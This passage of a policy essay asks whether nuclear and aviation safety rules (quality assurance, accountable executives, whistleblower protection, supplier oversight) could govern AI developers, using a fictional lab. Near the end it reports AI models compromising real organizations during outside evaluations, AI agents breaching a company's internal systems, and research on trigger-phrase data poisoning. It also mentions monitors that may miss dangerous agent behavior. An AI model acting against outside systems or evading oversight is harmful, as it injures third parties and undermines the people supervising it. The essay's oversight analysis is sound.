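An AI developer has no comparable figures, so the first four conditions would apply only once someone had built a credible risk model. The other conditions depend less on such a model. If Wexcombe gave its internal agents access to the open internet, they could harm outsiders, a type of accident that an analysis of a closed system would not have considered. Wexcombe would need approval for that reason alone, without any estimate of the likelihood.

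The condition on methods may be the most useful of the eight. Suppose Wexcombe replaces its hacking test with a new one, on which W-1 scores 17 percent instead of 23, and keeps the 20 percent limit. W-1 would then pass although the model has not changed. Section 50.59 requires approval for a new method unless the NRC has already approved it for that use. A change within an existing method also needs approval unless the results are conservative or essentially the same. NRC staff concluded in 1997 that a plant could not validly judge a change by comparing results from two different methods, and had to run the same method before and after. Wexcombe would have to run both tests on W-1 and on older models, then show where the old limit falls on the new scale.

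AI tests go out of date quickly, so approving each replacement could become a bottleneck. The NRC says its own rule can similarly discourage plants from adopting better computer models. Under its proposal, the agency could approve a company's process for checking its methods, and the company could then switch methods within that process. An AI agency could copy this, but it would need to heed ACRS's general warning about the proposal, that removing prescriptive requirements could create new vulnerabilities.

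### "Conformity to nothing"

The main objection to QA for AI developers starts from the gap between conformity and adequacy. It runs as follows:

1. A QA program checks work against a standard.
2. The check is worth something only if people outside the company agree that the standard is good enough.
3. AI developers have no such standard.
4. So a QA program at an AI developer would certify conformity to nothing.

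Premise 1 is true, but the standard can be minimal. The criteria on document control, identification, records and audits need only the company's own plan to check against. If the saved copy of W-1 that passed the safety tests is not the copy Wexcombe put on sale, something has gone wrong, however people define a safe model. The same is true if an engineer approves their own code or a failed test is missing from the file.

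Most of the disagreement is over premise 2, and nuclear history is evidence against the strong version of it. Section 50.55a, the rule that made engineering codes binding on nuclear plants, came a year after Appendix B. Engineers already had codes, so the plants did have standards. But much of what QA staff checked against came from promises each company had made in its own application, and those promises mattered because a regulator had reviewed and accepted them.

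An AI developer's safety framework could be the standard its quality program checks against. The state laws already require a company to comply with its own framework. To serve as a licensing basis, the framework would also have to be accepted by someone with the power to reject it, which those laws do not require.

British nuclear regulation offers a way to judge adequacy without a detailed standard. The operator writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction in the British nuclear industry to 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their frameworks. Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for AI have so far mostly relied on the developer's failure to find a problem with a finished model.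 In established practice, the case starts with the design and also covers why the developer built the system as it did. They also warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely rubber-stamps a decision. A weak regulator would have trouble telling such a document from a real argument.

Premise 3 is mostly right about models. Nuclear engineers have prescriptive design rules, such as limits on the size of flaws in a weld, and nobody has written the equivalent for a model's weights. The premise is much less accurate for the systems around the model, because access control, network isolation and software testing all have established standards.

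The NRC's own proposal is also evidence against the idea that QA is pointless where the design is unproven. The lighter program in Appendix T would be open only to plants that repeat a design already built and operated, without significant changes, because they can rely on designs and manufacturing methods that somebody has already checked. A first-of-a-kind plant would still have to meet all 18 criteria. ACRS suggested reconsidering the restriction, partly because suppliers might otherwise need two QA programs. Frontier models are closer to first-of-a-kind plants, so by the NRC's logic their developers should expect more checks on their work. The comparison is limited, though, because a first-of-a-kind reactor still uses steel and concrete that engineers understand.

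The objection therefore shows that QA can't be the only requirement, but it doesn't justify rejecting QA altogether. A developer with a perfect QA record would have shown that it kept its commitments, but someone else would still have to judge whether those commitments were adequate.

### What the frameworks promise

Research suggests that many of the promises in AI companies' safety frameworks are weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, named the capabilities that would make them pause development, or had a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

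A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52 percent. The researchers chose the criteria, so the score doesn't measure safety. But it suggests that a government could write a fair part of a minimum standard by copying commitments that at least one company has already made. The rest, including any limit on acceptable risk, would have to be written from scratch.

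*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines what the framework requires and what it only encourages or allows. The paper finds that the framework calls for evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks and lets the chief executive release systems more dangerous than its ordinary rules would permit. If that reading is right, the framework contains few requirements that an inspector could check OpenAI against.

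### Four changes, judged by the nuclear rule

ARI complains that developers can revise their safety commitments "at will". Revisions by three companies in 2025 and early 2026 show what a rule like section 50.54(a) would have changed.

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. The new version stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI first confirmed that the risk had changed and announced the adjustment. Under licensing, each of these changes would have counted as a reduction in commitments and needed the regulator's approval. Once the regulator had accepted the clause about rivals, however, OpenAI could invoke it without reducing any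 commitment, so an agency would have to refuse or narrow such clauses at the start.

Anthropic's framework requires stronger security for models above a certain level of danger. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that this security had to stop, leaving out employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the stronger rules. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the company had weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. Under the nuclear rule, Anthropic would have needed permission before making the change. If the agency had used its full 60 days, Anthropic would have had to release Claude Opus 4 about seven weeks later or release it on time with the original security.

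Google DeepMind's revision of September 22, 2025 mostly added provisions, including a threshold for harmful manipulation and coverage of models that might interfere with their operators' ability to shut them down. Section 50.54(a) would require additions like these to be filed but not approved, so it would not have delayed them.

The largest change came on February 24, 2026, with version 3 of Anthropic's framework. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3 dropped that unilateral commitment and turned some of the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It also added regular public risk reports and a safety roadmap. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe.

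Section 50.54(a) has no exception for a company that swaps one commitment for another, so under a similar rule, dropping the pause would have needed approval even though other parts became stronger. California's law, which was in force by then, required only that Anthropic publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An agency might well have accepted Anthropic's argument, but it would have decided before the change took effect and could have asked for something in return.

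The agency could not have refused on any settled ground. A nuclear company asking to reduce a commitment has to explain why its program still meets the 18 criteria, and the NRC can find that it doesn't. AI has no equivalent criteria. A rule against unapproved reductions could be applied to AI developers now, and it would make every reduction visible and slow. But deciding which reductions to allow requires a minimum that the developer's framework must still meet afterward.

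The agency would also have to decide whether its silence on a proposed reduction in a company's commitments counts as approval or refusal. If silence counts as approval after 60 days, as in nuclear power, an understaffed agency will let reductions take effect without reviewing them. If it counts as refusal, companies will be stuck with outdated commitments. A reasonable rule would treat silence as refusal when a company wants to drop a release limit or a condition for stopping, and as approval for everything else.

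### A government minimum

ARI proposed such a minimum in August 2026. A federal regulator would require every framework to cover five areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; cyberattacks; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and autonomy, including loss of control. For each one, the company would have to explain how it tests for the risk and why those tests are sufficient. It would also have to set thresholds in terms of model behavior or test results, say when it will notify the government, and state the conditions for stopping development or deployment. This last requirement would partly close one of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found, since few companies had named the capabilities that would make them pause.

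ARI's plan separates "compliance assurance", which checks whether a company follows its framework, from "adequacy assurance", which checks whether the framework meets the federal minimum. Accredited private firms might eventually help with compliance, but the government would never delegate adequacy judgments. Similarly, a nuclear QA audit can check whether a plant's flood protection was built as designed, but judging whether the design is adequate requires estimating how high the river can rise.

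The regulator would revise the minimum on a fixed cycle, and each version would have to protect the public at least as well as the last. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if better science allowed this without reducing the margin of safety. That exception will be hard to apply, since nobody can yet measure a model's margin of safety. A rule against dropping any requirement is much easier to enforce, so a cautious regulator would probably fall back on it and keep some requirements long after they stopped being useful.

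Rules that can be tightened but not loosened also affect what companies promise. A developer that can't easily withdraw a commitment has a reason to make it vague, and one that expects its best practice to become everyone's legal minimum may not disclose it. A legal minimum limits the harm from vague commitments, because companies must meet it whatever they promise. Getting companies to disclose their best practices is harder, though a leading company may welcome a rule that forces its rivals to match its spending.

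ARI's plan leaves the actual thresholds to the regulator. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) supports starting with broad principles, supervising closely how companies apply them, and writing more specific rules as knowledge improves. The argument assumes that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practice is adequate than at writing detailed rules. It also assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, which makes judging adequacy difficult too, so the paper urges governments to build that capacity quickly. If they don't, a few crude rules that an ordinary inspector can check, such as keeping hazardous tests off the internet, would protect people better than a principle that nobody is equipped to apply.

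## Who inside the organization answers for safety

People inside a company have to apply the regulator's minimum standards, even when doing so delays a launch. The FAA requires each airline to put one executive in charge of both safety and the budget, and to fill five management jobs with people whose experience the agency checks. The NRC requires nuclear plants to give their quality assurance staff enough independence to object. Federal law also protects employees in both industries who report problems.

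### One executive who controls the money

Federal aviation rules (14 CFR 5.25) require an accountable executive to have final authority over the operations covered by the airline's certificate, control the money and staffing for them, and keep ultimate responsibility for their safety performance. The executive may hold another job too, so a chief executive can qualify, but a safety director who has to ask someone else for a budget can't.

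Larkfield Air, the fictional airline with the snowy mountain route, needed to load more fuel so that its captains would be willing to abandon bad approaches. Its safety director could recommend the extra fuel, but only someone who controlled the budget could order it. When that person is also responsible for safety, nobody can blame the finance department for refusing the fuel.

The executive must also approve the emergency plan, review safety performance regularly and order corrections when it is poor. The executive appoints managers who must report on how well the SMS is working. If Larkfield's executive had never heard about the unstable landings, an inspector could read those reports and see whether the managers had left the landings out or the executive had ignored the reports.

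The weakness of this arrangement is that the same person is responsible for both safety and profit. Nothing in section 5.25 lets anyone else in the company overrule a bad decision.

### Five managers with the right experience

An accountable executive doesn't need to know how to fly or repair an airplane. The airline must therefore employ qualified people full-time in five positions, according to section 119.65 in the eCFR, *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*. The FAA can approve fewer or different positions if the airline shows that it can still operate with the highest degree of safety. The airline lists the managers' names in its manual and must tell the FAA within 10 days if a manager changes or a position becomes vacant.

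Section 119.67 sets minimum experience for four of the five jobs. The figures below are for an airline with large aircraft and come from the FAA rules in force in January 2024. The last column lists who might hold a similar job at Wexcombe, the fictional AI developer.

| Position | License | Main experience required | Wexcombe's counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of operations | Airline transport pilot | 3 of the last 6 years managing flight operations, and 3 years as captain | Head of training and internal deployment |
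| Chief pilot | Airline transport pilot | 3 years as captain in the same category of aircraft | Head of agent supervision |
| Director of maintenance | Mechanic | 3 of the last 6 years maintaining or repairing aircraft, and 1 year as a supervisor | Head of changes to released models |
| Chief inspector | Mechanic, for at least 3 years | 3 years in maintenance, 1 of them as an inspector, and 1 year as a supervisor | Head of testing |
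| Director of safety | None | No set minimum | Head of safety |

According to the FAA's *Required Management Personnel Qualification Summary Forms and Quality Audit Forms*, applicants submit managers' resumes, and the agency uses the resumes and references to confirm the managers' experience. An airline can request an exception for someone with comparable experience. All five managers must be "qualified through training, experience, and expertise". The director of safety has to meet only that standard, which is looser than requiring years of experience as a captain or mechanic.

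### Quality staff who can go over their managers' heads

Criterion I of Appendix B in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, separates the people who check work from the pressure to finish it, on the assumption that people under that pressure will sometimes accept bad work. Quality staff must have the authority and freedom to identify problems, start or recommend solutions, and verify that those solutions are carried out. They must report to a high enough level of management to be sufficiently independent of cost and schedule. Whoever is responsible for quality at a site must have direct access to the managers needed to do the job. Beyond that, a company may organize its quality staff as it likes.

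Direct access matters because warnings weaken as they move up through management, as Altman and colleagues found at troubled nuclear projects. If a company has four layers of management, and each passes on a serious warning undiluted four times out of five, the warning reaches the top intact about 41 percent of the time.

Criterion I only ensures that quality staff can reach senior managers and don't report to the people they inspect. It doesn't let them overrule the chief executive.

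### Protection for people who report problems

An independent quality department is little use if its staff expect to be fired for reporting problems. *Employee protection* (2011), section 50.7 of the NRC's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids companies that hold or seek a nuclear license, and their contractors, from punishing employees for certain acts. These include telling the NRC or the employer about a possible violation, refusing to do something illegal after pointing out that it is illegal, and testifying to Congress. Companies also may not use employment contracts or settlements to discourage these acts.

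An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages and damages. The NRC can also fine the company, or suspend or revoke its license. Employees who report a problem can still lose their job for a legitimate, unrelated reason. The 2026 text of the eCFR's *Employee protection*, which covers plants licensed under a newer process, has nearly identical rules.

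Aviation has its own statute, reproduced in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*. OSHA is the part of the Labor Department that handles these complaints. Employees of airlines, aircraft manufacturers and their contractors have 90 days to file. The case then runs like this:

1. The employee shows that a protected report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. It need not have been the main reason.
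2. The company can still win, but only by proving with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.
3. The department has 60 days to investigate. If it finds reasonable cause, it orders reinstatement, which takes effect even while the company contests the finding.

The second step is important because the company usually has most of the evidence about why it fired someone.

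### Boeing's safety system on paper and in the factory

Boeing is a manufacturer, so the FAA's 2015 rule on safety management systems (SMS), known as Part 5, didn't cover it. The FAA had asked for views in 2009, and Boeing answered that it expected a formal SMS to have "small" benefits for its own safety and preferred voluntary adoption. In 2015 it promised to implement one as part of a settlement with the FAA. After the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, Boeing set up a permanent safety committee of its board and a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up. In 2020 the FAA accepted the SMS of Boeing's airliner division as meeting the intent of Part 5. The following year Boeing appointed a chief aerospace safety officer.

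Congress, meanwhile, had ordered an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. Its findings appeared in February 2024 in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. Over a year, the panel, which included specialists from NASA and the FAA, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analyzed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each. It interviewed people at six Boeing sites, from line workers to a board member, and also spoke to FAA staff.

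The panel used mostly qualitative methods. It reported that "many" employees lacked some piece of knowledge, but it gave no percentages and did not compare Boeing with another manufacturer. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the employees before their interviews. The briefings would be more likely to hide problems than to invent them, so they probably did not make the findings too harsh.

Boeing's procedures for its safety management system (SMS) reflected the international and FAA frameworks, but many employees did not know what the system was for or how it worked. The main manual changed between 2022 and 2023, with only the words "Major Rewrite" to explain the changes. Boeing counted how many people had finished SMS training but did not measure what they had learned. It had detailed procedures for using the SMS on product safety decisions, but none for identifying which business decisions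 affected safety.

Reporting was weak too. Employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to take concerns to their managers, and the panel couldn't confirm that anyone systematically recorded and resolved them. Managers could end up investigating reports from within their own chain of command.

The panel also examined a group much like a nuclear plant's quality staff. The FAA authorizes more than 1,000 Boeing employees to inspect parts and approve designs on its behalf, and they must act independently of the company. Boeing had moved these employees under separate management. The panel judged this an improvement but found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough. Some engineers said they still answered to their old supervisors despite the reorganization.

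Senior pay also gave safety a modest role. Product safety accounted for about 4 percent of the annual bonus award for 2022.

In January 2024, a month before the panel finished, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that four bolts were missing, and Boeing had no record of the work in which its staff removed them. The panel did not investigate the incident but wrote that quality problems during its review had deepened its concerns. In September 2024, the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

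Boeing's system was voluntary, which may be part of the explanation but can't be all of it. According to a statement at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, the panel's report showed the need for "a real SMS with teeth". But the FAA had already judged Boeing's system against Part 5 and accepted it, so the system would also have passed under a compulsory rule with the same check. The panel learned more because it asked employees how they would report a hazard, and an inspector of AI companies should do the same.

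### Who would answer at an AI company

The accountable executive role carries over to AI labs. Most developers already have someone who meets all four conditions, and an inspector could confirm this by asking who approved the last few budgets and who could have refused. An AI version should also require that the executive control computing power, since a safety team with plenty of money and staff still can't test a model if the company is using all its chips for a training run.

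Choosing the accountable executive would need care at some companies. According to Mascellino, Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg signed the White House accord for their companies, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. A signature doesn't show who controls a company's budget. OpenAI could name Brockman as its accountable executive only if he has final authority over its operations, money and staff. At Google, the head of Google DeepMind runs model development, but the agency would probably have to insist on Pichai unless DeepMind's head also controls DeepMind's budget and computing power.

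The requirement to have certain managers carries over to AI labs in part. Wexcombe could fill the five jobs in the table and report vacancies right away. When Jan Leike left as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, the public learned about it from Leike's own post on social media. A regulator shouldn't have to depend on such posts to learn that one of these jobs is vacant.

The experience requirements carry over to AI labs only if an agency first establishes which experience counts, perhaps including work on smaller models or on security in other industries. No agency licenses people to supervise AI agents or test models, so a rule could not require a license. Few people have years of experience either. The first models that outside researchers estimated to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations came out in early 2025, so a rule requiring three years in charge of such training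 would have excluded almost everyone in December 2026. Until the agency decides which experience counts, it could apply the looser test for a director of safety and interview the candidates.

### Independence at an AI developer

Under the accord, an internal team checks a company's safety controls and reports to an independent committee of the board. Reporting to the board goes beyond what Criterion I requires. But the accord, as Mascellino describes it, does not require the team to be independent of cost and schedule, or give it power to hold up a release. It also does not require an accountable executive, set minimum experience or protect staff who object. Boeing had a board safety committee for more than three years before the panel began its review, so a committee alone is weak reassurance.

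Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) that these companies should have internal auditors, who judge whether risk management works and report to the board instead of to senior management. He says auditors could find ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He also concedes that auditors add friction, that senior managers can capture them, and that they help only if they can recognize a bad practice. He bases his argument on how other companies operate and has no data on AI developers that had tried internal audit.

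Criterion I carries over to AI developers, with the correction, based on Boeing's experience, that moving the staff who test models into a separate department isn't enough if product managers still influence the testers' pay, promotions and layoffs. An inspector could check who set each tester's last raise, which releases the testers objected to, and what then happened to those testers and releases.

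Even independent staff can get used to a problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, after studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had documented damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, until engineers who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe.

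Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, find the same conditions at AI companies. Competition makes safety work look like delay, and each release without a disaster seems to justify the next. Safety findings may not reach the people who decide, and the companies largely oversee themselves. They also argue that a company can complete every required safety process and still drift, because the drift happens through approvals that follow the rules.

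The paper's evidence is suggestive at best. All three of its case studies ended in disaster, so they can't show how often drift leads to one. The paper acknowledges that looser safety policies might also reflect honest learning, and proposes that learning should follow new safety information while drift should follow competitors' moves. By that test, Anthropic's 2026 argument that it should not pause while less careful rivals continued would count as evidence of drift, and Google DeepMind's added risk thresholds as evidence of learning. But a handful of revisions is far too few to settle whether labs are drifting or learning.

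The most practical of the proposed remedies is to require a written record of every safety objection, a written answer to it, and a way to take it to someone who doesn't report to the managers who want to release the model. That would fit easily into a quality program, which already requires a report on each failed test.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety.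 Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI has a real interest in controlling sensitive information, and mishandling it would be a legitimate reason for dismissal under any of the laws described here. But a company that wanted to punish criticism could give the same reason, which is why the aviation statute makes the employer prove it.

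The researchers might not have qualified for that protection. The aviation statute protects information given to the employer or the federal government, and METR is neither. The NRC's list of protected acts is open-ended, but it doesn't mention private evaluators either. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it uses the aviation statute's burden of proof. SB 53 covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the power to act, if the reports concern a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the three had first raised the same matters inside OpenAI, they might have had a claim based on those reports.

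Exit agreements are another gap. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company or risk losing vested equity. OpenAI then said it would not take anyone's equity and released former employees from the terms. A version of section 50.7 would have prohibited any such agreement that discouraged someone from going to the regulator, but it would not have protected general criticism.

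Employee protection would therefore work for AI labs only with two things that are now missing: an agency that can receive reports and threaten a license, and enough binding rules that an employee can point to a violation. If developers are to rely on outside evaluators, the law should also protect staff who give an approved evaluator information within the agreed scope of its work. Companies would object that this puts trade secrets at risk. A rule listing in advance what an evaluator may see could address this concern.

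In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An inspector could check this by counting internal safety reports. If OpenAI's staff had filed, say, 40 a month before October 2026 and 15 a month afterward, with no drop in the number of models or agents, the fear would look justified.

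## Suppliers, contractors and work done by AI

Much of the work that a company's safety depends on is done by other companies, where its managers have less control. Airlines pay repair firms to overhaul aircraft, nuclear plants buy valves and switches, and frontier developers rent computers and buy training data. Under section 121.363 of the federal aviation regulations, an airline may contract out its maintenance but remains primarily responsible for the airworthiness of its aircraft. Criterion I of Appendix B similarly lets a nuclear plant delegate the work of its QA program but not the responsibility for it.

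This principle can apply to AI developers immediately because it doesn't require measuring anything. But it isn't enough by itself. The airline rule was already in force in 1996, when a contractor's mistakes destroyed a ValuJet airliner.

### ValuJet Flight 592

On May 11, 1996, a ValuJet DC-9 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades about ten minutes after leaving Miami, killing all 110 people on board. The NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997) traces the fire to oxygen generators in the cargo hold. The generators make oxygen for passengers' masks through a chemical reaction that can heat the casing to 500°F.

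ValuJet had sent three other airplanes to SabreTech, a repair company in Miami. Mechanics there removed about 144 old generators from two of them, and only about six of the canisters had already been used up. The job called for a safety cap on each live generator, but SabreTech had no caps in stock and neither company obtained any. The canisters then reached the DC-9 as follows:

1. Seventy-two people logged about 910 hours on the job, and SabreTech had no consistent way of briefing each new shift. Its contract charged it $2,500 for every day an airplane was late.
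2. Two mechanics signed to certify that the work was complete. One recalled an instruction to "go out there and sell this job". An inspector who knew that the caps were missing also signed, after hearing that the parts department would take care of it.
3. The boxes went to the shipping area. A manager wanted the floor there cleared because a potential customer was coming to inspect the site.
4. A stock clerk took the green tags on the canisters to mean that they were empty. The tags actually said "Repairable". The clerk repacked the boxes, and a colleague wrote "Empty" on the shipping ticket.
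5. ValuJet's staff loaded the boxes onto Flight 592, although the airline had no authority to carry hazardous materials.

An auditor checking the paperwork for missing signatures would have found none. ValuJet's instructions didn't explain how to store or dispose of the oxygen generators, while Alaska Airlines' instructions for the same job told mechanics to set off every generator before disposing of it.

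ValuJet had audited SabreTech in February 1996 and sent it a list of problems. In March, ValuJet found that some remained, and it still had no written reply when the airplane crashed. ValuJet also had three representatives at the site, two of them hired from consulting firms. One remembered seeing generators without caps and warning SabreTech's staff that they were dangerous, but the staff denied it.

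The FAA carried out 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of ValuJet after certifying it in 1993, but no inspector in charge of ValuJet's maintenance completed an inspection of its contractor SabreTech. One inspector began an inspection in January 1996 but left within about three hours to deal with a different contractor. The FAA inspector assigned to SabreTech also oversaw 30 other certificate holders.

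The NTSB blamed SabreTech for mishandling the generators and ValuJet for failing to oversee its contractor. It also blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold, which the NTSB had recommended in 1988. It concluded that the airplane would probably not have crashed with that equipment. Its 1997 recommendations included having the FAA monitor contracted maintenance as closely as in-house maintenance, requiring an inspector's signature on any job involving hazardous parts, and reviewing inspectors' workloads.

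A 2015 rule ordered by Congress requires airlines to be "directly in charge" of essential and scheduled maintenance that contractors do for them. The contractor must follow the airline's manual. The airline must also give the FAA a list of its maintenance contractors, with the address and type of work for each, and update it monthly. To be "directly in charge", the airline's representative only has to be available for consultation, and the FAA's *AC 120-106A* allows consultation through photographs and other remote methods.

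The list would also work for AI developers. Wexcombe, the fictional developer, could name every outside company with access to its weights, training systems, agent monitors or test environments. Inspectors could then visit those companies, which the FAA's ValuJet inspectors failed to do. The National Academies committee concluded in 2024 that a regulator can't ensure safety by overseeing each company separately, because knowledge can get lost between them. The committee gave the example of Boeing's door plug, whose missing bolts were removed during repairs to a fuselage part that had arrived damaged from a supplier.

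### How a nuclear plant buys a part

Under Criterion IV, a nuclear plant's purchase documents must state the requirements the item has to meet and, where necessary, oblige the supplier to run its own QA program. Criterion VII requires the plant to evaluate the supplier, inspect the work at the factory or on delivery as appropriate, and have evidence on site that the item conforms before anyone installs it. The plant must also reassess its suppliers, more often for important or complex items.

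Many useful parts come from companies with no nuclear QA program. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, known as Part 21, sets out a procedure called dedication for qualifying them. Suppose Tarnbrook, the fictional nuclear plant, buys a pressure switch from an ordinary catalog. Its engineers list the switch's critical characteristics, the properties it needs to do its safety job, such as closing at 80 pounds per square inch even after 12 hours at 300°F. Tarnbrook tests for those properties, and can also visit the factory or study the switch's past performance. If the switch passes, it counts as equivalent to one made under a nuclear QA program. Dedication isn't allowed when a critical characteristic can be verified only by inspecting the item during manufacture.

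Dedication carries over to the ordinary software that AI developers buy. Wexcombe could dedicate a log-storage program by confirming that it keeps every record, prevents agents from altering the records and handles a heavy load. The method doesn't work for AI models from other companies. If Wexcombe bought one to monitor its agents, the critical characteristic would be detecting dangerous behavior, including kinds that nobody has anticipated, and no test on delivery can verify that. Wexcombe could still use such a monitor, but only alongside a safeguard that works when the monitor fails.

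Part 21 also makes suppliers report defects. If a company that makes nuclear-grade valves discovers a bad batch, it has 60 days to work out whether the flaw could create a substantial safety hazard. If it can't finish in that time, it must send the NRC an interim report. Once it confirms the hazard, it has five working days to inform a director or senior officer, who then has two days to notify the NRC. A written report, due within 30 days, must include the valves' locations, as far as the company knows them. Any officer who knowingly fails to notify the NRC faces a civil penalty.

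Makers of ordinary commercial parts are exempt, and whoever dedicates the part takes on the duty to report. The NRC divided responsibility this way partly because a petitioner complained that earlier rules had led suppliers to drop their nuclear programs or refuse to sell to plants. The NRC revised its definition of a commercial part in 1995.

Part 21 could apply to AI suppliers only after an agency exists to receive the reports and has defined which products and services count as safety-related. It would also need shorter deadlines. A supplier that discovers a flaw can take more than two months to notify the NRC, and an AI developer may release a new model in that time. Most of the time allowed is for evaluating the flaw.

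### What frontier developers buy

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had compromised real organizations during tests run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. According to The Record, Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular that left the test machines connected to the internet. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that the instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. Like the word "Empty" on the shipping ticket in the ValuJet case, this was a false statement that nobody had checked. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither company knew about the connection until extra monitoring revealed it.

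Criterion IV would have required the contract to specify a closed network, and Criterion VII would have required someone to check that it was closed by trying to connect out before the first test. Both criteria carry over to outside evaluation, though they suit a contractor such as Irregular better than a government evaluator such as AISI.

A security breach can start with a supplier's supplier. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* links a breach at Mercor, which handles data for AI companies, with outsiders' access to a restricted Anthropic model. Mercor's breach came through LiteLLM, a software supplier that allegedly had fake security credentials from another company, Delve. If so, a buyer who had only asked for LiteLLM's credentials would have learned nothing useful. FAA rules let a certified repair company pass work to an uncertified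 one only if the certified company stays directly in charge and verifies the result by test or inspection. A similar rule for AI would require each company in the chain to test its own supplier's work.

Testing works less well on training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 planted documents could make models of very different sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. If Wexcombe bought a billion documents that included 250 planted ones and read a random million, it would have about a 22 percent chance of seeing any of the planted ones, and it might not recognize one if it did.

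A small developer can't expect to inspect a giant cloud company's data centers, and it would be wasteful for hundreds of customers to inspect the same building. The agency could certify data centers itself, as the FAA certifies repair companies. But SabreTech's FAA certificate didn't prevent its mistakes, so Wexcombe would still have to check the parts of the service it configures itself, such as who can log in.

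| Purchase | What Wexcombe's contract would require | What Wexcombe would check | Criteria IV and VII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | A closed network, live monitoring and immediate notice of any escape | An attempt to connect out before the first test | Carry over |
| Training data and human raters | The source of each dataset, the raters' qualifications and the names of subcontractors | Raters' answers to questions with known answers | Conditional: need a way to detect planted data |
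| Business software | A list of the systems it may reach, and prompt notice of flaws | Permission settings, before connection and after each update | Carry over |
| Cloud computing | Limits on who can reach the hardware and the weights | The data center's certificate, and Wexcombe's own settings | Conditional: need a certification scheme |

### The October 2026 entry into Anthropic's systems

Safety rules for AI labs may need to cover ordinary business software. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in less than 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed limited access, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). The agents got in through weaknesses in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales.

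The two companies disagree about how serious this was. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarizes reporting by the *Washington Post*, which had seen a draft of Cathedral's report. Cathedral said it had gained access to meeting notes, salary details and internal chats about advanced models. It called the result a wake-up call, because weaknesses in everyday software could endanger even the most advanced organizations.

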